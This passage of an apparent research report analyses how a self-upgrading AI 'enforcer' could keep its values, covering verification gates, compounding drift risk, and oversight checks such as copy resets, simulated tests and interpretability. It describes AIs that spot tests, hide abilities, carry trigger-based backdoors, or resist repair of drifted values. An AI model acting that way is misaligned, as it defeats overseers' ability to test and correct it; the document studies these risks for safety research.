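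Fallenstein and Soares review this kind of work and argue that it was the best available formal model of how an agent reasons about more intelligent successors. They accept that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. Their approach makes the difficulty precise, but it describes agents quite unlike any that people are likely to build.

### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance.

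Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, including how it would respond to every situation it could meet. They assume that rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. Every policy that involves self-modification can then be replaced by one that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust, and because nobody could build a powerful agent that way.

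An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, even though pressing green both times would pay more, and so it would have a reason to modify itself. To prove that the agent has no such reason, Demski and colleagues first assumed that it never faces a problem like this. They admit that this amounts to "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

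They then tried a narrower assumption, roughly that the agent expects its later choices to be at least as good as any it could fix in advance. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, examines what happens if that expectation is slightly wrong. The proof doesn't enlarge an error of ε, so the agent might expect to gain up to ε by modifying itself. This incentive goes away only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The work of Tětek and colleagues is a reason to take even small errors seriously, because an agent that accepts a loss of ε now may lose much more later.

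The agents in these theorems may change what they do, but they evaluate every change with the same utility function and initial beliefs. An enforcer's successor, with new concepts and greater intelligence, might not share either exactly. *Embedded Agency* treats building a more intelligent successor that remains trustworthy as a harder version of the tiling problem, and the 2025 theorems do not solve that harder version.

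### A candidate that defeats any perfect gate

An enforcer could avoid reasoning about its successor's design by adopting only upgrades that pass a test, called a *gate*. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

Suppose somebody has built such a gate. A saboteur can then write a candidate program that runs a copy of the gate on its own code, and behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computing, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

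The argument works for any standard that depends only on what a program does, provided some programs meet it better than others. "Upholds the constitution" and "performs well on tests" are both such standards. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying mathematics is old. Rice's theorem of 1953 already ruled out a general method for deciding nontrivial questions about what programs do. Their version adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, and they checked the main proofs by computer.

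They also ruled out several ways around the result. Asking the gate only to find one improvement in a list does not help, because the list might contain one program that behaves badly if the gate picks it and well otherwise, with every other entry a copy of the current system. Letting the gate flip coins does not help either. If such a gate were wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could work through every sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict, which would make a perfect gate possible after all.

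Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder in practice for a saboteur to write the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, and the saboteur can learn how the gate works by watching its decisions. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults people, because a person is not a program that always halts with an answer.

A time limit blocks the argument. If the gate examines a limited number of candidates and considers only what each does within a fixed number of steps, it can run them all and check what they do. The saboteur's candidate cannot finish in time, because it would have to run the entire gate inside itself. The gate can therefore judge every candidate without error, but only on what it does before the time limit.

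Moser and colleagues then show how a system can get steadily worse while passing this perfect but limited gate. In one example, the original system can solve all 100 tasks, but none within the time limit, so none count. Each upgrade makes the system fast at one more task but unable to do another.

| Upgrades | Tasks solved quickly | Tasks solved slowly | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
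|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The gate accepts all 50 upgrades because the measured score rises every time, but by the end the system has lost half its real ability. This can happen without a saboteur or any program that refers to itself. It could easily happen to an enforcer, because some of the most important effects of a change in values would appear slowly. A week-long test might show that new police robots obey the constitution, but it wouldn't show whether they would still obey it after 50 years in power.

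Retesting periodically with a longer limit would reveal any loss that falls within the new limit. Moser and colleagues recommend this but do not establish how fast a system could deteriorate if whoever proposes the upgrades adapts to the schedule of longer tests. The risk over many rounds also depends on how often a gate makes mistakes, which these theorems do not address.

The impossibility result applies only to a gate that must never make either kind of error. A gate that rejects every upgrade never accepts a bad one, but a more useful cautious gate would accept only upgrades that came with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, works this way. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues for a similar requirement in practical systems, partly because AI has made formal verification easier.

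A proof-checking gate is safe as long as its axioms are true and the proof is about the right property. Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many improvements, but an enforcer needs only enough of them to keep its lead. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful upgrades would come with proofs, so we can't tell from it whether such a gate would be too slow. The bigger problem is probably that nobody knows how to state "upholds the constitution" precisely enough to prove it about a neural network.

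An enforcer could also restrict itself to upgrades that are easy to check, such as a faster chip or a rewritten routine that provably gives the same results as the old one. Everitt and colleagues note that some self-modifications only save computing time and leave behaviour essentially unchanged. Such upgrades would be enough if the enforcer needed only more speed, but not if it needed new ideas.

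Upgrades must not be able to change any such gate. Perrier argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) that when a system can rewrite the parts it uses to recognize itself, there is generally no fixed standard for deciding whether the later system is the same one. The Gödel machine avoids this problem because its standard of proof stays fixed. An enforcer could also keep its standard fixed, but it would then have to judge ever more capable successors by a standard that its original designers wrote.

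### Goals that lose their meaning

A goal can also fail without anyone changing it. Goals refer to things in an agent's model of the world, and an agent that learns enough may replace that model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc pointed out that the original goal may then no longer be well defined. He called this an "ontological crisis", from "ontology", the philosophical term for an account of what exists.

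Suppose a constitution requires an enforcer to keep citizens alive. In the enforcer's first model, every citizen is either alive, which is worth 1, or dead, which is worth 0. It later adopts a more detailed model based on cells and molecules, in which some frozen bodies fit neither description. The enforcer has to assign these bodies a value before it can decide how much effort to spend protecting them.

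De Blanc explored a mathematical way to do this. The agent looks for a translation between the states of the two models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible. It then gives each new state the average value of the old states it corresponds to. If a frozen body corresponded 70% to "alive" and 30% to "dead", it would be worth 0.7, and the enforcer would save eight frozen citizens rather than five living ones. The procedure gives a definite answer, but the constitution's writers might have found it absurd. Another reasonable way of matching the models might give 0.2, and the old goal does not determine which value is right.

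Some agents avoid ontological crises because their goals refer only to their own inputs. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, utility depends on the agent's history of actions and observations, and a camera image stays the same whatever theory the agent has about it. But such an agent can satisfy its goals by feeding itself false images. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* defines utility in terms of the agent's model of its environment to try to prevent this self-delusion, but that makes the goal vulnerable when the model changes. An enforcer would have this vulnerability too, because a constitution refers to people rather than to the enforcer's inputs.

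Goal-content integrity is little help in an ontological crisis. The enforcer still wants to keep its goal, but it doesn't know which of several new goals would preserve it. If it refused to adopt the new model, it would be policing people who understood the world better than it did.

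## How small risks add up over many upgrades

No automatic gate can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else, so an enforcer that keeps upgrading will probably run some risk of value drift each time. If every upgrade carries the same independent risk e, the enforcer's values survive n upgrades with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each upgrade carries a 1% risk of losing the values, they have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 upgrades and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. For the values to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades, the enforcer would have to keep the risk per upgrade near 1 in 100,000. If it needed only about 106 doublings to reach the estimated physical limits, it could accept a risk of about 1 in 10,500 per doubling for the same 99% chance.

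### Risks that fall with each upgrade

An enforcer might get better at checking its successors as it becomes more capable. Suppose the first upgrade has a 1% risk of failure and each later upgrade has half the risk of the one before. The risks are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed that sum, even if the failures are not independent, so the values have at least a 98% chance of lasting through any number of upgrades.

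The table gives the chance that values survive if the first risk is 1% and the risks are independent.

| How the risk changes | After 100 upgrades | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the upgrade | 95% | 93% | 87% |
| 1% divided by the square of that number | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Halves each time | 98% | 98% | 98% |

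In the second row, the values are certain to fail eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival falls to half only after nearly 10³⁰ upgrades. An enforcer that needs only a few hundred upgrades can ignore the difference between this schedule and one with a finite total.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a falling schedule of risk to a gate that tests each proposed change. The designers choose a total allowed chance of error, such as 5%, and the gate assigns a shrinking part of it to each test: half to the first, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third. The chance that the gate ever accepts a change that is not an improvement then stays below 5%, no matter how the changes depend on one another.

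The drawback is that later tests reject most good upgrades. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their gate would accept a candidate that beats the current system in 55% of comparisons, when each test allows at most 512 comparisons. It would accept the candidate 24% of the time on the first test, 4.6% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. Even the best possible test would accept it at most 4% of the time on the fortieth. They also proved that such a gate will accept only finitely many upgrades if the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit. To keep accepting upgrades, the gate needs to collect more evidence in later tests.

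*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. As an agent approaches the highest possible score, the remaining gains get smaller and harder to confirm. Both guarantees apply to a score the designers chose, so they would protect an enforcer's values only if that score measured those values correctly.

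### A blind spot that every version shares

The risks of an enforcer's upgrades would probably not be independent. If its designers misunderstood how neural networks hold goals, every version might inherit the misunderstanding and rely on it when checking the next one.

Suppose the checking method is equally likely to be sound, in which case upgrades carry no risk, or to have a blind spot, in which case each upgrade carries a 2% risk. The average risk is still 1%, but the values now have a 57% chance of surviving 100 upgrades and a 50% chance of surviving 1,000. The basic formula therefore greatly underestimates the chance of long-term survival. However, care with later upgrades cannot raise that chance much above 50% unless somebody finds the blind spot, because it depends almost entirely on whether the original method was sound.

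After 100 upgrades without drift, an observer should be 88% confident that the method is sound and put the risk of drift at the next upgrade at about 0.2%. The risk appears to have fallen, although no enforcer has become safer. The same effect has complicated research on how AI agents fail during long tasks. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord suggested that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each unit of work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he later concluded that the risk probably falls during a task.

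However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Running each task several times helps to tell these explanations apart. When Zhao did this with data from the evaluator METR, the results for five leading models counted against a constant or falling risk, though they rested on assumptions that Zhao could not verify from the data.

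An enforcer could not rerun its own history in this way. Its record of passing tests would also be weak evidence against drift if the blind spot kept those tests from detecting it.

Shared errors can also grow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it has already selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots. Errors may also build on each other within a single task. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 33% of tasks four times as long. It solved 22%, which is consistent with early mistakes causing later ones.

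### Errors that later versions repair

Repairing drift keeps the risk from building up indefinitely. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of causing drift, and each later round has a 20% chance of undoing it. In the long run, the enforcer would have the right values about 95% of the time, however many upgrades it made.

But an enforcer whose values have drifted may resist repair. If this made one drift in ten permanent, the risk of permanent drift would be about 0.1% per upgrade, and the chance of avoiding it would fall to 37% after about 1,000 upgrades instead of 100. Repairing the other nine would greatly slow the buildup of risk but not stop it.

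Current AI agents often fail to correct mistakes even when they have the evidence to do so. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. Evidence against it appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents repair errors overall. It does suggest that an enforcer would need more than access to the right evidence.

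Repair also has to keep up with any steady pressure against the values. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AIs in which staying aligned with humans reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned AIs to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value. The same could happen within an enforcer made of many AIs if departments that cared less about the constitution grew slightly faster.

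### Goals that grow back

In his July 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel proposed building the repair into the AI itself. He argues that if somebody deleted the sentence stating an AI's goal, nothing in most present systems would bring the goal back. A person's honesty could regrow, because it also exists in habits, memories and relationships. Goertzel says that an AI "possesses" a goal if its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would regenerate both the goal and the goal's control over what the AI does after damage to them.

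His earlier paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), described a rule that steers deliberate self-modifications back towards the original goal. The newer proposal extends this to changes the AI does not intend, such as forgetting and tampering. It models how far the AI is from securely holding its goal as a distance that damage increases and repair reduces.

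As a simple model, suppose each upgrade moves the enforcer's values by at most one unit, and repair then removes half of the accumulated distance from the original values. That distance is at most 1 after the first upgrade, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it never exceeds 2. Without repair, it could reach 100 after 100 upgrades. If repair removed only a tenth of the distance each time, the limit would be 10. Waiting longer between upgrades leaves more time for repair, so the enforcer can safely make larger changes.

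Goertzel argues that such an AI still needs a gate. Repair can undo many small changes, but one approved change that is too large could destroy the memories and connections from which the goal would regrow. A gate without repair is also insufficient, because it checks deliberate upgrades but does nothing about gradual wear. He would have the gate measure how well the AI has recovered before allowing the next change.

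This is one of the few proposals that would stop small drifts from accumulating. The compounding formula would still apply to rare changes too big to repair, which would carry some risk e each time. The proposal also has no experimental support yet. Goertzel suggests damaging copies of his own OmegaClaw agents in a controlled way and timing their recovery, but he had not yet run those experiments when he wrote.

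A reader of the essay pointed out that the mechanism measures movement away from the present goal but doesn't distinguish damage from justified correction. An AI might therefore undo a correction and restore the old mistake. This is a problem even for an AI that is supposed to resist revision of its values. If its designers gave it a crude interpretation of the constitution, the mechanism would restore that interpretation after it was corrected.

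### Why classifying upgrades is not enough

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate could limit the total risk while letting a system improve forever. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate would accept an unsafe candidate at step n, and let tₙ be the chance that it would accept a safe one. Scrivens set two conditions:

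- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
- The sum of all the tₙ is infinite, so the system never stops accepting improvements.

Scrivens proved that a gate cannot meet both conditions if it classifies candidates from overlapping evidence and its risk falls according to a power law. Overlapping evidence means that any result a safe candidate might produce, an unsafe one might produce too. To reduce δ, the gate has to insist on more extreme evidence, which safe candidates also produce less often. This gives a limit of the form

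tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the evidence overlaps and β is less than 1. Suppose the risk falls as 1/n² and β is 2/3. Then the chance of accepting a safe upgrade falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), and the sum of those chances is finite. The gate eventually stops accepting anything. The argument works for every power law that gives a finite total risk, though not for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n).

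Scrivens also found the most that any classifying gate can achieve over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the gate gives every candidate a score, and safe candidates score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. Over a million steps, with a total risk budget of 1, the gate may accept only one unsafe candidate in a million. This requires a threshold so high that the gate accepts only about 87 safe candidates in a million, even though the budget is loose enough to allow one unsafe acceptance on average if every candidate is unsafe.

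A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe avoids the problem, because δ is zero at every step. Scrivens's example starts from a system known to be safe by some margin. The gate accepts a small adjustment if a bound on how fast the system's behaviour can change shows that the adjustment cannot use up the margin. Such a gate would accept about 500,000 improvements in a million steps, assuming it can prove half of the safe ones.

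Scrivens tested this gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after some initial training. All 50 changes tested inside the approved region were safe, and 8 of the 100 tested outside it were unsafe. The gate would have accepted an estimated 35% of safe changes. But Scrivens estimated the bound on the model's behaviour from samples instead of proving it, and keeping perplexity below a limit is very different from upholding a constitution.

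A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), compared the two kinds of gate on simulated robots. All 18 classifying gates failed, including some with perfect accuracy on their training examples. To go beyond the first approved region, the proof-based gate repeatedly checked the improved system in full and drew a new region around it. This usually worked, but in one experiment the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions. In one of that experiment's five repetitions, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks.

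A test on the much larger model Qwen2.5-7B exposed a different weakness. The model passed every full check when the check used only 10 harmful prompts. When Scrivens used 50, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was unsafe at the end of training. The proof can only extend what the full check has established, so an enforcer with a poor definition of its values would carry that defect through its upgrades.

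### When the number of upgrades is finite

An enforcer approaching technological maturity doesn't need infinitely many upgrades, so Scrivens's impossibility theorem does not apply to it, but the limit for a fixed number of steps still does. If the evidence is as weak as in the million-step example and the risk budget is the same, a classifying gate would have to examine nearly three million candidates to accept 106 upgrades.

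That figure depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. If safe candidates scored four standard deviations higher than unsafe ones, the gate could accept 106 upgrades from about 195 candidates, and with a total risk budget of only 0.01. Classification may therefore be good enough for an enforcer that has strong evidence and not many upgrades to make. Scrivens allows for this case, and lists others in which the theorem may fail or a gate may be unnecessary:

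- The evidence separates safe and unsafe candidates perfectly.
- The system can change only in discrete steps.
- Every permitted change is far from being unsafe.
- Designers restrict upgrades in advance to a kind that they have already verified.

In principle, an enforcer could raise the separation from one standard deviation to four by combining 16 independent tests, because separation grows with the square root of the number of tests. Shared blind spots would largely prevent this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If an enforcer's tests were that closely correlated, combining 16 of them would raise the separation only from 1 to 1.13, and adding more tests could never raise it above 1.14.

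Those models are old, and forecasting differs from checking values. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Successive versions of an enforcer would probably all be accurate and share a developer and an underlying design.

### How often to upgrade

Refusing to upgrade has its own danger if rivals keep advancing. Suppose each upgrade carries a risk e of ruining the enforcer's values, and the yearly danger of defeat is a multiplied by the number of years since the last upgrade. If the enforcer upgrades every T years, upgrading costs it an average risk of e/T a year, and falling behind costs it aT/2. The total is

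e/T + aT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2e/a).

Suppose e is 0.01 and a is 0.0002. The best interval between upgrades is then 10 years. Upgrading and falling behind each add a risk of 0.1% a year, for a total of 0.2%. The enforcer has an 82% chance of lasting a century with its values intact, but only a 14% chance of lasting a millennium.

The model assumes that an upgrade is equally risky however long the enforcer has waited. If a longer wait made the next upgrade larger and more dangerous, shorter intervals would be better. The model also leaves out any time the enforcer needs for repair, which is a reason to wait longer.

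At the best interval between upgrades, the total danger is √(2ea) a year, so reducing e through better checks helps survival as much as reducing a by the same factor through a better ban on rival research. Reducing either to a hundredth of its value cuts the total danger to a tenth and raises the chance of lasting a millennium from 14% to 82%. But the best interval falls to one year with the better checks and rises to a century with the better ban.

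A one-time improvement of either kind is not enough for a million years. If *a* stays the same, a 99% chance of lasting that long would require a risk of about 1 in 4 trillion per upgrade and an upgrade every 26 minutes. As long as *e* and *a* stay constant, however small they are, the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero.

The outlook is much better if the risks keep falling. If the enforcer started with the same risk of 0.2% a year and halved both e and a every century, it would still upgrade every 10 years, but its values would have a 67% chance of lasting forever.

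## Proposed ways to check an upgraded version

An enforcer can lower the risk of each upgrade only if it can check whether the new version still holds the old values. Part 6 of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several checks, mainly for AIs whose values might drift as they learn. An AI's values might be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, as human values seem to be. If its goals were instead kept in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction would be enough to protect them.

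### Learning about a new weapon

Suppose an enforcer upholds a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and scientists under its rule learn to build microscopic machines that copy themselves. The machines could clean up oil spills or destroy a continent's crops, and the people who wrote the ban had never thought of them. The enforcer now needs AIs that know the field well enough to inspect laboratories and predict what rivals might build. Learning the field must not change those AIs' goals.

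Finnveden and colleagues propose first experimenting on copies of a trusted AI to find the smallest change that gives them the new knowledge. The enforcer would then test those copies thoroughly before giving any of them access to a laboratory.

One of the new inspectors might find a company whose oil-eating machines could be turned into a weapon with a week's work. To decide whether the ban covers them, the enforcer can load a fresh copy of its original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and explain the case. The explanation could influence the verdict, so it would be safer to load many copies, give each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. If they still disagree, the enforcer can choose a wasteful but safe answer, such as closing the company. The method works less well if understanding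 the case takes a year of studying physics, because the copy is no longer fresh by the time it rules.

The enforcer can reset the AIs that carry out routine inspections to a tested state after every visit. This gives them little time to drift and lets testers concentrate on short sequences of events. An AI that researches what rivals might invent next cannot work this way, because it would forget everything it had found. Finnveden and colleagues suggest instead that copies of this AI supervise it. The copies would spend much less time on the subject and would have to approve every insight or design.

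These supervisors may be unable to tell whether each step is wise, but they are supposed to stop anything catastrophic. Even a supervisor as intelligent as the researcher is easier to fool if it has spent only an hour on a year's work, though it is also less likely to have absorbed the researcher's errors.

The enforcer can also give the same task to several nearly identical AIs and follow the majority, much as error correction does with copies of a stored bit. But voting corrects only random drift. If studying the weapons convinces every copy that the ban is foolish, voting won't reveal the change. AIs that train on one another's output may also pick up traits that reviewers can't see in that output.

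Before the inspectors start work, the enforcer can put them through simulated inspections. In one, a laboratory director might offer the inspector a share in the weapon. In another, the inspector might discover a plot while out of contact with every other AI. Finnveden and colleagues propose simulating more crises than ordinary days, and using the most resource-intensive tests only when there is a reason for suspicion. The testers might drift too, since they see the same material as the inspectors. If a few testers notice and report the drift, the enforcer can reset both groups.

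Testers cannot simulate some situations. A disloyal inspector might behave well until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could find them, so no test would expose it. A working weapon based on physics that the testers did not understand could also trigger the bad behavior. One remedy is to supervise an AI closely whenever it meets something that nobody could have tested.

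The enforcer can also try to read an AI's internal computations. Supervisors might see that an AI inspector was trying to work out whether it was in a test. They might also edit its beliefs so that it was certain the situation was real, then watch what it did. If they monitored only the parts of its mind that reveal its goals, they could notice a change in those goals without reading the argument that caused it. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly transparent AGI if it chose designs partly for their transparency and spent heavily on analysing them.

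If none of these checks works, an enforcer can refuse to study a subject that might make its values drift. This is a poor option when the subject is a new weapon, because its makers would then know more about it than the enforcer does. For the same reason, Barnard and colleagues rejected the idea of an atomic inspectorate that did no research.

### When the new version is more capable

The simulated tests need testers at least as competent as the AI they test. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could always meet this condition only if it never improved its AI technology. This is a serious limitation for an enforcer that must upgrade to keep its lead. The procedures work much better for an AI that learns new facts, like the weapons inspectors, than for a successor whose reasoning its testers cannot follow.

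A more capable AI is also more likely to notice that a simulated laboratory is fake, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says current models are getting better at spotting inconsistent data and obstacles that look like part of a test.

OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. But OpenAI warns that evidence strong enough to justify confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. An enforcer's long record of passing tests would therefore be weaker evidence of how it will behave after each upgrade.

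Finnveden and colleagues suggest making the new system only slightly stronger than each tester and having several testers with more processing power check each of its decisions. The testers' numbers and speed are meant to make up for the difference in strength, an idea taken from a 2018 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

This works only if the testers can break a hard question into pieces they can answer. Suppose the stronger AI designs a detector for self-copying machines, and the enforcer wants to know whether it has a deliberate blind spot. If the detector has 1,000 components, a crowd of testers can check each one. If the blind spot comes from how two components work together, they have to check almost 500,000 pairs, which a large enough crowd could still do. But the blind spot might depend on a physical principle that none of them knows. Extra speed then helps only if they would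 eventually discover the principle themselves.

The testers also need to make different mistakes from one another, but copies of one AI would probably overlook the same things. Keeping the capability gap small may also be difficult, because developers often find out how capable a new system is only by testing it. If the system hid some of its abilities, the gap would be larger than the testers believed.

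### Upgrading in small steps

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described many of these checks 13 years before *AGI and Lock-in*, but for emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. Operators could save an emulation in a trusted state, make copies, test them exhaustively in staged situations and observe their software directly. Each copy would work for a short time and then accept being deleted before its values could diverge. Billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force.

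The same method could produce upgrades. Thousands or millions of copies would try different kinds of education or software changes, and the best performers would become the template for the next generation. Shulman expected most software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Finnveden and colleagues note that some of these techniques would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and perhaps on AIs too.

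Searching through so many candidates requires very accurate loyalty tests. Suppose that 1% of a million altered copies have drifted from the enforcer's values, and the tests catch 99.9% of those. Ten drifted copies pass, along with 990,000 loyal ones. If the enforcer chose at random, it would have about a 1 in 99,000 chance of picking a drifted copy. But it chooses the best performer, which may well be one of the ten if losing a scruple improves performance. Shulman warned that intense competition could force emulations to adopt productive changes even if they increased the risk of insanity or altered values.

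Shulman also suggested how two powers that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any member could alert the world to a violation. An enforcer might adapt this by having two separately designed lines of AI approve each other's upgrades. The two lines would be less likely to miss the same problems than two versions of the same design.

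Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a related procedure for an institution made up of emulations. The institution would enhance its members in small steps, testing each change on a few of them and letting the others examine the results before the change spread.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AIs in a 2007 paper and summarized the proposal in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008). Gradually lesser intelligences would connect a vastly superhuman AI to people and check at each step whether the AI was trustworthy. The AI at the top would work out the likely consequences of a moral system, and people would judge whether they were acceptable. Armstrong thought people were hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging those consequences.

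The chain would be slow to build, because each AI can be only as advanced as its creator can understand. LessWrong's *agi chaining* adds that Armstrong did not expect the chain to produce anywhere near the best possible future, since the AIs would learn only from present human values. That is hardly a drawback for an enforcer meant to preserve the values of one period. The delay is a greater problem, because rivals who skipped the checks would gain on the enforcer.

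In a chain like Armstrong's, the older AIs have to stay in service so that the newest can explain itself through them, one link at a time. An enforcer that retired each version when it was replaced would lose this connection to its origins. Even if every version stayed in service, explanations could go wrong along the chain, which might need 106 links, one for each doubling up to the estimated physical limits. If each link had a 1% chance of badly misunderstanding the one above, an explanation would reach the bottom intact only about a third of the time.

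Whether small steps are safer than one large one depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. In one, the overseer looks for sabotage hidden in code. They used the results to estimate how skill on each side rises with general capability. The overseer's estimated chance of success generally fell as the opponent's advantage in capability grew.

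They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which became the overseer for the next step. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to two invented games. In both, the final system is 800 Elo points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general capability. The overseer beats an equally capable opponent 97% of the time in one game and half the time in the other.

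| Number of steps | Success in a game that favours the overseer | Success in an even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

Intermediate steps help a great deal when the task favours the overseer, though too many add their own risk. Otherwise a single step is best, and even that will probably fail. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps, and they caution that errors at one step might affect the next. An enforcer should therefore prefer upgrades whose faults are easier to find than to hide. This probably includes a faster routine that must give the same answers as the old one, but not a new way of interpreting the constitution.

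### Improving the tools and not the judge

An enforcer could also improve only the systems that work for it, without changing the mind that holds its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution with very complex goals might have a central interpreter that decides what the goals require, while its other AIs simply aim to do what the interpreter wants. The interpreter could then stay unchanged while those AIs became much more capable.

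Supervisors would check whether each of these AIs could predict the interpreter's rulings and whether it was motivated to follow them. They could test the predictions against the interpreter's actual rulings. The motive would be easier to check than a whole constitution because it is simpler. An AI that wanted to follow the interpreter would also ask about unfamiliar cases, whereas one with its own slightly mistaken version of the values might act without asking. A flaw in the interpreter would affect all of these AIs, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

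The servants do not need broad goals of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that superintelligent abilities could come from a large collection of AI services that each perform particular tasks, such as translation or engineering design. Some would develop new services, so the technology could keep improving without any agent rewriting itself. An enforcer that worked this way could upgrade its weapons-research service repeatedly without changing its interpreter.

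Drexler also argues that an advisory service can set out options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks without being designed to get its advice accepted. That design would matter a great deal to an interpreter less intelligent than its advisers. But Drexler recognizes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing but harmful, and he claims only that AI services would reduce the problem of controlling AGI.

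The interpreter could often understand its servants' reports without understanding their research. It would not need to know physics to understand that a laboratory's machines could destroy a continent's crops within a month and that closing the laboratory would prevent this. Armstrong proposed the same division of labour between people and a superhuman AI. The interpreter would still have to trust the forecast or ask other services to check it.

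The interpreter would have more trouble with a question its concepts did not fit. Suppose that, a century later, the self-copying machines operate inside human cells and half the population would die without them. The interpreter would have to decide whether the machines are a banned weapon or part of the people the constitution protects. Its ruling may depend on how the services describe the machines using its existing concepts. The services would then have a good deal of power over the values, even if nobody had changed the interpreter.

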